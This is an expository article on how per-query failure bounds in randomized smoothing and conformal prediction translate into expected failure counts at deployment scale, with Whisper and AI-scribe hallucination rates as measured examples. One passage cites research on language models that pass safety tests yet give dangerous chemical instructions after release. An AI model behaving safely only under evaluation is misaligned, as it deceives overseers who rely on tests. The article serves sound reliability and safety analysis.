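# Per-Query Failure Probabilities at Deployment Scale

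## What a guarantee with probability 1 − α per query promises

Some machine learning methods attach a mathematical guarantee to each answer a model gives. The guarantee might be that small tampering with the input won't change the answer, or that a short list of candidates contains the correct one. Most such guarantees can fail, but they hold with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number that whoever runs the method chooses beforehand. A query is one input that the system answers, and α, the per-query failure probability, is the maximum probability that the guarantee is false for one query.

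Researchers mostly study these guarantees one query at a time. A deployed system answers a great many queries, so a failure probability that looks negligible for one query can still produce many failures. How many there may be depends first on exactly what the guarantee states, which people often misread.

A parcel service can make the same kind of promise. Suppose it undertakes that any parcel it accepts today will arrive by noon tomorrow with probability at least 99%, so that α is 0.01. Someone who sends a single birthday present can stop worrying. A mail-order shop that sends 50,000 parcels a year has accepted, perhaps without noticing, an average of up to 500 late ones. Both customers have the same promise, which in general form reads:

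for each query, P(guarantee false) ≤ α.

Two things in this short line need care: the inequality sign, and the P.

### A limit, and what it limits

α is an upper bound on the probability that an answer fails. It is a setting of the method, and the bound comes from a proof, not from counting failures. If α = 0.001, the true failure rate could be one in a thousand, one in ten thousand, or practically zero. But the guarantee gives no reason to count on a rate below α, so a cautious planner with no other evidence has to work with α itself.

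A probability has to be over something random, so we also need to ask what is random in the P. The same wording on the receipt could mean that the 99% is an average over all addresses, or that it applies to each address separately, with only the day's traffic left to chance. Suppose the vans never reach one hill farm before two in the afternoon, so every parcel to the farm comes late. The service can still keep its promise if the 99% is an average, but not if it applies to each address.

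In a machine-learning system, the randomness can come from the noise the algorithm draws, the labelled data used to set the system up, or the query. Randomized smoothing and conformal prediction, two widely studied methods with per-query guarantees, differ in where the randomness comes from.

### Two methods and their failures

Randomized smoothing defends classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are changes, often too small for a person to see, that an attacker makes to an input to change the classifier's answer. The method runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent class. If one class wins by a wide margin, no small change to the input can overturn the result, so the method can issue a certificate that the answer stays the same for every perturbation smaller than a given radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified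 Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that the margin can justify when the noise is Gaussian. They note that a perturbation of radius 1.0 could change one pixel of an image by 255, the full range from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 each. Nobody can compute the margin exactly for a neural network, so their procedure, CERTIFY, estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies, and an unlucky draw can make it look wider than it is. A failure is a certificate whose radius is too large, meaning that some perturbation inside it changes the answer.

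Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. For a model that predicts house sale prices, the method runs the model on a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training and records how far off each prediction was. With α = 0.1, it picks a margin of error wide enough to have caught the true price in about 90% of those cases, and puts the same margin around the prediction for each new house. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the resulting guarantee marginal coverage: the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. A failure is a set that misses the true answer. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, provided that the calibration examples and the new query are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. However, a bad model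 produces larger sets, potentially infinite ones.

In both methods, "failure" means something somewhat different from what a user would expect. A smoothed classifier can label a cat as a dog and still have a valid certificate, because the certificate concerns only whether the answer is stable. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier with the least noise labeled 67% of images correctly. About a third of its answers were wrong, although the chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1% for each image. Conformal prediction comes closer to the ordinary sense of being right, because its guarantee concerns whether a set of candidate answers contains the true one. But a set that contains the true answer and forty others still counts as a success.

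### What is random in each

In smoothing, the image is fixed and only the noise is random. The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove holds "over the randomness in CERTIFY". It therefore applies to each image separately, wherever the image comes from, including an unusual image or one that an attacker chose before the algorithm drew its noise. This corresponds to the parcel service's stronger promise, which covers the hill farm.

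CERTIFY abstains, issuing no certificate, when the winning class did not win clearly enough, and an abstention never counts as a failure. So α limits the probability that a query produces a false certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are false. If CERTIFY abstained on nine queries out of ten with α = 0.001, up to 1% of the issued certificates could be false on average without violating the guarantee.

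The guarantee in conformal prediction is marginal, meaning that the probability averages over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new query. Coverage can therefore differ between kinds of query. Prediction sets for ordinary suburban houses might nearly always contain the true price while those for converted barns miss it half the time, and if barns are rare, the average can still reach 1 − α. The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but an operator normally draws only one and uses it for every query that follows, so coverage with that set may be above or below 1 − α.

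The two methods also differ in how far the real failure rate is likely to fall below α. With smoothing, it is probably lower than α because the radius formula assumes the worst classifier that could have produced the estimated margin. A real network is usually not that classifier, so a certificate can be true even if the estimate behind it is too optimistic. With conformal prediction, the failure rate is usually much closer to α. The threshold is set so that about a fraction α of the calibration examples fall outside it, and if the calibration set is reasonably large, about the same fraction of new queries will too. A user of conformal sets with α = 0.1 should therefore expect roughly one set in ten to miss. With smoothing at α = 0.001, the user should expect at most one query in a thousand to end in a false certificate, and probably fewer, but can't tell how many fewer.

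### Failures that nobody sees

A user can't tell a false certificate from a true one by looking at it, because both consist of a class and a radius. To expose a false one, the user would have to find a perturbation inside the radius that changes the smoothed classifier's answer, which is the search that the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary. The operator would also struggle to check it. Exact verification methods existed in 2019, but Cohen and colleagues reported that year that none had been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the internal values that a network computes), and ImageNet classifiers were far too large for them. The operator could rerun the procedure with fresh noise and many more copies of the input, which would make an error less likely but still give only a probabilistic guarantee.

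For a conformal set, the obstacle is simply that the user does not know the true answer and so cannot check whether the set contains it. The answer may become known later, when the house sells or the laboratory result comes back. An operator who collects such outcomes can count the misses and compare their rate with α. A false certificate normally goes undiscovered unless an attacker exposes it.

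### The α of research and the N of deployment

Cohen and colleagues ran CERTIFY with α = 0.001 in nearly all their experiments, on the full test set of CIFAR-10 (10,000 small images) and on 500 images from ImageNet. Angelopoulos and colleagues give α = 0.1 as their example, and values from 0.05 to 0.2 are common in conformal work. These values were sensible for their purpose. Cohen and colleagues wanted to report, for each classifier, the percentage of test images that it labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. A few false certificates among thousands hardly change that percentage, and they note that for small α it differs negligibly from the true one and is not very sensitive to the choice of α. Whether 0.001 is small enough for a service with many users is a separate question.

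Research on language models has the same mismatch. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. The paper is concerned with behaviour that carries no formal guarantee, such as a model that refuses to explain how to make a dangerous chemical in every test and then explains it to somebody after release. A guarantee with a known α is a better starting position, but the gap in scale is the same.

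The deployment scale N is the number of queries a system answers over the period considered. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, gives an idea of how large N can get, though the certificates above are for image classifiers, so its traffic doesn't show how often either method fails. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a report on an OpenAI press briefing, gives the figure in early December as "more than 1.2 billion". In *OpenAI*, an interview with the company's consumer product lead for ChatGPT, Kantrowitz reports a rise from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in about 60 days. An operator who fixed α at the start of that rise would have had a fifth more users under the same α by the end.

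The official figures for queries are older than those for users. In 2025 OpenAI told the news site Axios that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, as Digital Trends reported. That is consistent with a paper by OpenAI and academic economists, cited by the software vendor Panto, which reports 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users by July 2025. This works out to just under 2.6 billion messages a day, or about 26 per user per week. At that rate, 1.2 billion people would send around 4.4 billion messages a day, but the rate has probably changed. Newer users may write less than the early enthusiasts did, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), from the end of June, reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time and for a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's regular usage data, updated to September 2026 in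 *Signals individual data* (2026), break messages down by topic, age group and country but give no daily total.

Kantrowitz asked whether twenty prompts in one conversation make twenty searches or one, and the same question applies to N. For a per-query guarantee, N should fairly clearly count every run of the procedure that carries the guarantee, whether or not a person typed something to start it. Prompt counts will increasingly understate that number. OpenAI's "dots", the always-on personal agents that Mediasat describes, check a user's email and calendar and browse websites on a remote computer without being prompted, and one such errand may take many calls to a model. The 2025 figure of 2.5 billion a day is therefore best treated as a conservative value of N for the largest services, and is very likely too low by now.

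## From a rate per query to a number of failures

An operator who has chosen α and can estimate N will want to know how many failures to allow for and how likely the system is to get through the period without one. The average number of failures is at most N times α, and this bound requires almost no assumptions. The exact probability of at least one failure is harder to determine because it depends on whether failures on different queries are independent.

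### The average number

Let X₁ equal 1 if the guarantee is false on query 1 and 0 if it is true, and define X₂ to X_N in the same way for the other queries. The average value of each Xᵢ is then the probability that the guarantee is false on query i:

E[Xᵢ] = 1 × P(false) + 0 × P(true) = P(false) ≤ α.

The number of failures, F, is the sum of all the Xᵢ, so

E[F] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[X_N] ≤ Nα.

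This line relies on linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. *Linearity of Expectation* (Meyer, 2013), a set of MIT lecture slides, proves the rule by writing the average as a probability-weighted sum over all possible outcomes and then rearranging the terms. The proof doesn't assume independence. This matters because the queries to one system share a model and perhaps a calibration set or an attacker, so it would be hard to argue that their failures are independent. For example, if all of a shop's parcels travel in one van that breaks down one day in a hundred, the parcels are late together or not at all, but on average one in a hundred is still late.

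The queries don't need equal failure probabilities either. If half of the N queries each fail with probability α and the other half never fail, the average number of failures is Nα/2, which is within the limit.

### The chance of at least one

For some failures the exact count hardly matters. Jones and colleagues are concerned with high-stakes risks, where a single failure can be catastrophic, and there the operator needs the probability that F is 1 or more. The union bound limits it: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

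P(F ≥ 1) ≤ P(failure on query 1) + … + P(failure on query N) ≤ Nα.

The sum is never less than the chance of at least one failure, because it counts an outcome with two failures twice and an outcome with three failures three times. This also holds when failures aren't independent. With α = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure is at most 1%. With a million queries the bound reaches 1, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1.

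The limit on the average stays useful beyond that point. By Markov's inequality, the probability of k or more failures is at most Nα/k. If Nα is 1,000, the chance of 20,000 or more failures is at most 5%, however the failures depend on one another.

Independence gives a sharper answer. Suppose that each query fails with probability exactly α, whatever happens on the others. The guarantee then holds on one query with probability 1 − α and on all N with probability (1 − α)^N, so

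P(F ≥ 1) = 1 − (1 − α)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nα).

The approximation works because 1 − α almost equals e^(−α) when α is small. For α = 0.001, the two are 0.999 and 0.9990005. For queries with unequal probabilities p₁ to p_N, Jones and colleagues use 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), which they call the aggregate risk. If none of the pᵢ exceeds α, the aggregate risk can't exceed 1 − (1 − α)^N, so the simpler formula gives the worst case for independent failures.

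| α | N | Limit on the average number of failures (Nα) | Union bound on the chance of at least one | Chance of at least one if failures are independent and have probability exactly α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁴ | 10 | no information | 99.995% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁶ | 1,000 | no information | practically 100% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁹ | 1,000,000 | no information | practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁴ | 0.01 | 1% | 0.995% |
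| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 1 | no information | 63.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁹ | 1,000 | no information | practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁴ | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁶ | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 1 | no information | 63.2% |

The last two columns nearly agree when Nα is small, so an operator who can keep Nα at 0.01 loses almost nothing by not assuming independence. OpenAI reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in 2025. At that volume, even α = 10⁻⁹ would allow an average of 2.5 failures a day. If failures were independent and happened at exactly that rate, about 92% of days would have at least one.

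### Why one failure on average gives 63%

A deployment that averages one failure has no failures more than a third of the time. If a thousand operators each answer a million queries, and each query fails independently with probability 10⁻⁶, about 368 operators will have no failures, 368 will have exactly one, 184 will have two, and 80 will have three or more. Together they will have about a thousand failures, or one each on average, but only about 632 operators will have any, because some will have several. In general, when each of N queries fails with probability 1/N, the probability of no failures is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as N grows, so the probability of at least one failure approaches 0.632.

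These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events occur when there are many opportunities for them. With λ = Nα,

P(F = k) ≈ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The approximation is very good here because any probability it gives for the count is wrong by at most α, no matter how large N is. This follows from a sharpened form of Le Cam's theorem.

The typical deviation from the average is √λ, so the count varies less relative to the average as λ grows. With λ = 10, an operator would see between 4 and 17 failures about 97% of the time. With λ = 1,000, the count would usually fall between 940 and 1,060, and with λ = 1,000,000, it would usually be within 2,000 of a million. At that scale failures are practically certain, and the operator could plan for their number almost as if it were fixed. Connected failures can make the count vary far more without changing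 the average.

### Permitting failures and implying them

A per-query guarantee does not guarantee many failures, even at a large scale, because α is only an upper limit on the failure probability. The table's last column assumes that this probability is exactly α, which the guarantee does not establish.

With α = 0.001 and a billion queries, the guarantee allows up to a million failures on average. It is also consistent with a true failure rate of 10⁻¹², in which case the chance of any failure among those queries is about 0.1%.

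To show that there will be many failures, one needs a lower limit as well. If every query fails with probability at least β, the same sum with the inequality reversed gives

Nβ ≤ E[F] ≤ Nα.

This concerns only the average number of failures. An average of a thousand could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance that a million queries all fail together, and then the operator would most likely see no failures. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is no less than 1 − (1 − β)^N, and a large Nβ makes many failures practically certain.

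Under a mild condition, conformal prediction has a lower limit on its average failure rate, close to α, while randomized smoothing has no such limit. The claim that a method with a guarantee will still fail many times at scale is therefore roughly right for conformal sets, but unproven for smoothing certificates.

With either method, an operator with no other evidence still has to plan for an average of Nα failures, which may be reason enough to ask for a smaller α before release. But the inequality does not justify predicting a million false certificates.

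### A measured rate: invented sentences in Whisper

Counting past failures can also give a lower limit. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, writes down sentences that nobody said. In the spring of 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 audio segments, averaging ten seconds each, through the model twice. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. Invented text tends to change from run to run, so the researchers picked out segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added different invented cooking instructions in each run. Of the transcripts with invented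 text, 38% contained something the researchers classed as harmful, such as violence or a made-up health condition.

The reported rate of 1.4% is the share of segments (187 of 13,140) that failed in at least one of two runs. A rate per query should count each run separately, and Whisper invented text in 312 of the 26,280 runs, or 1.2%. Since 187 segments produced 312 bad transcripts, 125 segments must have failed in both runs. If failures were independent, only about two would have. Failures clearly concentrate on particular recordings, though this doesn't change the average. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the method misses any segment where Whisper invented the same text twice.

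The Associated Press investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. (Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.) Researchers told the AP that the trend would lead to tens of thousands of faulty transcriptions over millions of recordings. If 1.2% of the 7 million transcriptions were faulty, that would be 84,000.

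However, this calculation treats a whole visit as one query, while the 1.2% rate applies to about ten seconds of audio. If a visit lasts fifteen minutes, it contains ninety such segments, so N is 630 million and the expected number of invented passages is about 7.6 million. If failures were independent, about two in three visits would contain at least one invented passage.

The choice of unit also helps explain why other people's figures look so much worse. A University of Michigan researcher told the AP that he had found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. If failures were independent and occurred at a rate of 1.2% per ten seconds, about eight in ten 22-minute recordings would contain at least one, and public meetings often last longer. His audio may also have been harder to transcribe, but the length of the recordings could explain his figure on its own.

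These totals don't estimate the number of failures in clinics that used Nabla's tool, because Nabla fine-tuned the tool on medical language and requires clinicians to edit and approve the notes. Nabla also erases the original audio, so nobody can count the actual failures.

### How far a measured rate carries

A measured failure rate describes a particular version of a system. Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 still failed. Because they had selected those segments for having failed before, the retest could show old failures disappearing but not new ones appearing, so the fall of more than 90% may overstate the improvement. They also reran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new failure. This test was fairer but small, and its result is compatible with a true rate of new failures anywhere from about 0.01%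 to 2.2%, or about 100 to 22,000 failures per million segments.

The failure rate also depends on the input. In the 2023 runs, Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group, probably because people with aphasia pause for longer. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found much larger differences between collections of audio. He counted a clip as a failure if Whisper produced words where a speech detector found no speech, or repeated the same token six or more times in a row. Out of every 8,000 clips, one failed in a collection of curated read speech, 31 in conference calls, 235 in meetings recorded with distant microphones, and 4,376 in YouTube audio with heavy background noise. Koenecke and colleagues defined failure differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these. But a developer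 who applied the read-speech rate to the noisy YouTube audio would underestimate failures by a factor of more than 4,000. Whisper's large-v3 version still has about 4.6 million downloads a month, and its users presumably work with all of these kinds of audio.

The number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Physicians checked 356 drafts of their own notes and found invented information in 41 (11.5%). In nine of these, they judged that it could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The health system has more than 1.9 million patient encounters a year. If a scribe drafted a note for each and failed at the same rates, about 219,000 drafts would contain invented information,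 and about 48,000 would contain the serious kind. Physicians would correct many of these drafts before signing them, though in the pilot they made no changes to 15% of the notes that had editing records.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much the failure rate depends on the standard of review. They used AI models to check possible errors in 565 notes from three commercial scribes, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. When they reviewed a sample of the notes under different standards, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. At those rates, between 280,000 and 970,000 of a million notes from the same scribes would be counted as faulty, depending on the standard. A formal guarantee avoids this particular problem because it defines failure mathematically in advance.

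The number of failures also depends on the mix of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of unsafe responses from a language model by multiplying query volume by a measured failure probability. This is the same calculation as Nα, with an estimate in place of the limit. The estimate comes from 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts, all weighted equally. Real users send some prompts far more often than others, so the result applies to a deployment only if its queries produce unsafe responses about as often as those 90 prompts do.

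Counting failures cannot give a useful estimate of the failure rate when failures are too rare to appear in the sample. A test of 1,000 independent queries with no failures is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion queries. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a bad response to each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that the method did worse on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where it underestimated the risk from the worst query for all eleven models tested.

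## Randomized smoothing: how many certificates may be wrong

With randomized smoothing, the number of false certificates is probably well below the limit of Nα. The size of the gap depends on the only step where CERTIFY can go wrong.

### How CERTIFY arrives at a radius

CERTIFY tries to identify the smoothed classifier's answer, which is the class that the base classifier (the underlying network) returns most often under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. It also needs a conservative estimate of how often the base classifier returns that class.

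It works in two rounds. It first runs the base classifier on n₀ = 100 noisy copies and picks the most frequent class. It then draws n = 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many of them the base classifier puts in the picked class. From this count it computes p_low, a lower bound on the class's true probability p, which is correct with probability at least 1 − α. If p_low is above one half, CERTIFY returns the class with the radius

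R = σΦ⁻¹(p_low),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise it abstains.

Cohen and colleagues could keep the first round small because the base classifier usually puts most of the noisy copies in one class. The second round needs fresh copies because reusing the first ones would inflate the count for a class that came first partly by luck. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) make a similar criticism of an earlier method in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*. They argue that its confidence intervals for the class probabilities aren't enough for a rigorous certificate, because the method computed them without knowing beforehand which class was most probable.

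To turn the count into p_low, CERTIFY uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool for estimating a proportion. If k of the n copies fall in the picked class, the bound is the lowest probability at which a count of k or more would still have a chance above α:

p_low = inf { p : P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α }.

Suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 copies fall in the picked class and α = 0.001. The bound is then about 0.9890, slightly less than the observed 0.99. With σ = 0.25, CERTIFY returns a radius of about 0.573. Using 0.99 would have given 0.582, so the allowance for unlucky noise reduces the radius by about 1.5%.

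Cohen and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise, either CERTIFY abstains or the smoothed classifier returns the stated class everywhere within the stated radius. If p_low is at or below the true p, the radius theorem applies and the certificate is true. The certificate can therefore be false only if p_low exceeds p, which happens with probability at most α by the Clopper–Pearson bound.

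A wrong pick in the first round doesn't add to the risk. If the picked class isn't the smoothed classifier's answer, its true probability p is at most one half. CERTIFY issues a certificate only if p_low is above one half, so issuing one for the wrong class would again require p_low to exceed p.

### From ten false certificates to a thousand

With α = 0.001, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images may produce up to 10 false certificates on average, and certifying the 500 ImageNet images up to 0.5. A service that certifies a million queries may issue up to 1,000 false certificates on average.

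CERTIFY draws new noise for every input, so failures are independent when the inputs are fixed in advance, and the formulas for independent failures apply. Attackers who choose inputs after seeing earlier results, or who retry, complicate this. For the 500 ImageNet images, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most 39%, so the certificates behind the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet may all be true.

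Computing time limits N for now. An NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card took 15 seconds to compute one certificate on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At 110 seconds each, a million certificates would take one such card about three and a half years. Newer hardware is faster, but an operator with heavy traffic would probably still certify only some of the queries, and N should then count only those.

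### An average that hardly moves

Cohen and colleagues report "approximate" certified accuracy, the share of test images that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies at a given radius or more. A few of those certificates may be false, so the figure may be slightly too high.

Their Appendix D corrects for this. Let m be the number of test images and Y the number that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies at the radius in question. Let ρ be the probability with which the correction itself may fail. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

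certified accuracy ≥ [ Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m) ] / (1 − α).

The subtracted α covers the average number of false certificates, and the two terms after it allow for the number exceeding that average by chance. In Appendix H.2, Cohen and colleagues applied the correction to their 500 ImageNet images with α and ρ both at 0.001 and plotted the corrected and uncorrected accuracies against the radius. The two lines almost overlap. At a radius of 0.5, where the approximate accuracy is 49%, the formula gives 48.0%. They judged the difference negligible and reported the approximate figures everywhere else.

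This is sound for an average, because one false certificate among m images changes the accuracy by only 1/m. The total correction shrinks towards a value below α as m grows.

A count of false certificates grows with m instead. The proof in Appendix D rests on a limit for such a count, though the paper uses it only as a step towards the accuracy. Because the failures are independent and each has probability at most α, the number of false certificates among m queries is, with probability at least 1 − ρ, no more than

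mα + √(2mα(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.

The table applies both formulas with α = ρ = 0.001 and an approximate accuracy of 49%.

| Certified queries (m) | Reduction in certified accuracy (percentage points) | Limit on the average number of false certificates | Number that the false certificates exceed with probability at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.04 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 10 | 24 |
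| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 1,000 | 1,119 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.051 | 1,000,000 | 1,003,717 |

At a billion queries, the accuracy needs to be corrected by 0.05 percentage points, but up to a million certificates may be false. An operator who read only that the difference was negligible would have no reason to suspect that so many certificates could be false.

### Slack in the confidence bound

All these figures assume that CERTIFY overestimates p as often as α permits, but for some inputs it can't overestimate p at all. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains why the Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative. A count out of n can take only n + 1 values, so the bound also has only n + 1 possible values. It can therefore fail with probability exactly α for at most n + 1 values of p, and it fails less often for all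 others.

The effect is strongest for inputs that the base classifier finds easy. Even if all n noisy copies fall in the picked class, the bound is only α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for α = 0.001 and n = 100,000. If the true probability of that class is higher, the bound can't exceed it, whatever noise is drawn. An image therefore can't receive a false certificate if the base classifier assigns fewer than about 7 in 100,000 of its noisy copies to other classes.

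The slack shrinks quickly for harder images. At p = 0.9999, CERTIFY overestimates p only if at most one of the 100,000 copies is assigned a different class, when the expected number is ten. The probability of this is 0.0005, half of α. At p = 0.99, the probability of an overestimate is between about 0.0009 and 0.001.

How much the slack helps therefore depends on how many queries are easy, and quite a few may be. Cohen and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against the radius, and the curve falls gradually, then drops abruptly to zero. The drop comes at the largest radius that 100,000 copies can support, which CERTIFY returns when every copy agrees. Many of the images certified at that radius probably have a true probability above 0.99993.

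Voráček considers the slack wasteful, because CERTIFY certifies smaller radii than it could. He proposes a randomized bound, which draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose a point between two neighbouring Clopper–Pearson bounds. This bound fails with probability exactly α whatever p is. For example, take two samples and α = 0.05. If both samples fall in the picked class, the standard bound is 0.224, so it can never be too high for a class with a true probability of 0.5. The randomized bound is too high if both samples fall in the class, which has probability 0.25, and W is also below 0.2, so it fails with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

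Voráček proves that no other valid bound is tighter, and his radii are larger, especially for easy images. But an operator who adopts his bound loses the protection the slack provided. The limit Nα stays the same, but easy images, which previously contributed no overestimates, now contribute as many as α allows. When all n copies agree, the randomized bound is (α/W)^(1/n). If W is below α, the bound reaches 1 and the radius becomes infinite, so users should presumably cap the radius.

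### Why an overestimate often does no harm

If p is overestimated, the certified radius is slightly larger than the justified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). The certificate is false only if a perturbation with a size between these two radii changes the answer.

The shell is usually thin. For an image with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the theorem justifies a radius of 0.5816. In the one run in a thousand in which CERTIFY overestimates p, the excess averages less than 0.0001, and the radius it returns is too large by about 0.0008, or 0.14%. The shell can be thicker for easier images. At p = 0.9999, the justified radius is 0.930, and CERTIFY would return 0.953 if all copies got the same label, which has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of happening.

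Cohen and colleagues show that if the base classifier is linear and has two classes, even a thin shell just beyond the justified radius contains a perturbation that changes the answer. Neural networks aren't linear, and the smoothed classifier may stay stable well beyond that radius. Proposition 6 of Cohen and colleagues constructs an extreme case, a base classifier that returns one class inside a narrow band and another class everywhere else. The band is too narrow to contain half of the noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier returns the outside class at every point, and no perturbation can change its answer. Yet at the centre of the band the outside class may win with only 54% of the copies, for which the theorem justifies a radius of 0.1σ.

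CERTIFY also assumes that all the copies outside the picked class belong to a single rival. Feng and colleagues point out that this can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. If the top class has a probability of 0.6 and no rival has more than 0.1, the full version of the theorem gives a radius of 0.77σ, three times CERTIFY's 0.25σ. CERTIFY's certificate for this image would remain true even if it had overestimated p by a wide margin. Feng and colleagues propose T-CERTIFY, which bounds the top class and the runner-up separately and so certifies larger radii. Cohen and colleagues had observed, however, that most of the remaining copies typically go to one runner-up, so the gain is probably smaller for most images than in this example.

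A false certificate does harm only if someone also finds and uses a perturbation within the stated radius that changes the answer. An ordinary user who uploads a slightly compressed photograph is very unlikely to hit such a point by accident, because it would have to lie in a shell whose thickness is a fraction of a percent of the radius. An attacker could search for one, but usually has easier options. The certificate never covered perturbations larger than the stated radius, and an attacker who can use one of those gains nothing from a false certificate.

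Multiplying these considerations into a corrected failure rate would be wrong, because nobody has measured how often an overestimate coincides with a perturbation that changes the answer, and nobody can check directly with networks of this size. An operator with α = 0.001 and a million certificates can reasonably conclude that up to 1,000 may be false, that the real number is probably far smaller, and that no proof gives a better limit unless the queries are known to be easy.

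### PREDICT, which answers without a radius

A service often needs only the smoothed classifier's answer, and Cohen and colleagues provide a procedure for this, PREDICT, that takes less computation. It draws n noisy copies of the input, finds the two most frequent classes, and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them. PREDICT returns the leading class if the p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise. With n = 100, an answer on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds.

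Proposition 1 limits the probability of a wrong answer to α. "Wrong" means that the returned class differs from the one that the smoothed classifier would return if someone could compute it exactly. Two things have to happen for this. A wrong class has to lead in the sample, and it has to lead by enough to pass the test:

P(wrong answer) = P(wrong class leads) × P(no abstention, if a wrong class leads).

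Cohen and colleagues use a theorem by Hung and Fithian to show that the last factor is at most α. To prove the proposition, they replace the other factor with 1. This overestimates that factor when one class is clearly ahead, because a wrong class then almost never leads.

The bound α is generous. With two classes, n = 100 and α = 0.001, PREDICT answers only if the vote is at least 67 to 33. If the true probabilities of the two classes are practically equal, the probability of a wrong answer is about 1 in 2,300. It falls to about 1 in 130,000 if the right class has a probability of 55%, about 1 in 22 million at 60%, and less than one in a trillion at 70%. PREDICT mostly abstains on hard inputs, about nine times in ten at 60%.

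A clear lead doesn't reduce CERTIFY's error rate in this way, because CERTIFY has to estimate the size of the lead. The top class is clear for an image with p = 0.99, but the radius CERTIFY returns is still too large with probability close to α.

Cohen and colleagues measured how often PREDICT abstains on ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. It abstained on 12% of images with n = 100, 4% with n = 1,000, and 1% with n = 10,000. These rates also give a better limit on wrong answers. Whenever a wrong class leads, PREDICT abstains with probability at least 1 − α. Wrong leaders therefore can't be much more common than abstentions, and it follows that

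P(wrong answer) ≤ α/(1 − α) × P(abstention).

The inequality holds for each query, so it also holds for the average over all of them. For a million queries similar to the ImageNet test images, the limit on the average number of wrong answers falls from 1,000 to about 120 with n = 100, 40 with n = 1,000, and 10 with n = 10,000. An operator can get the abstention rate from the service's logs, so this is one of the few cases where ordinary operating data tighten a formal limit.

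The improvement depends on who sends the queries. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter an image so that two classes are almost tied, which makes PREDICT abstain often. If all queries were like this, the limit would return to about 1,000 per million.

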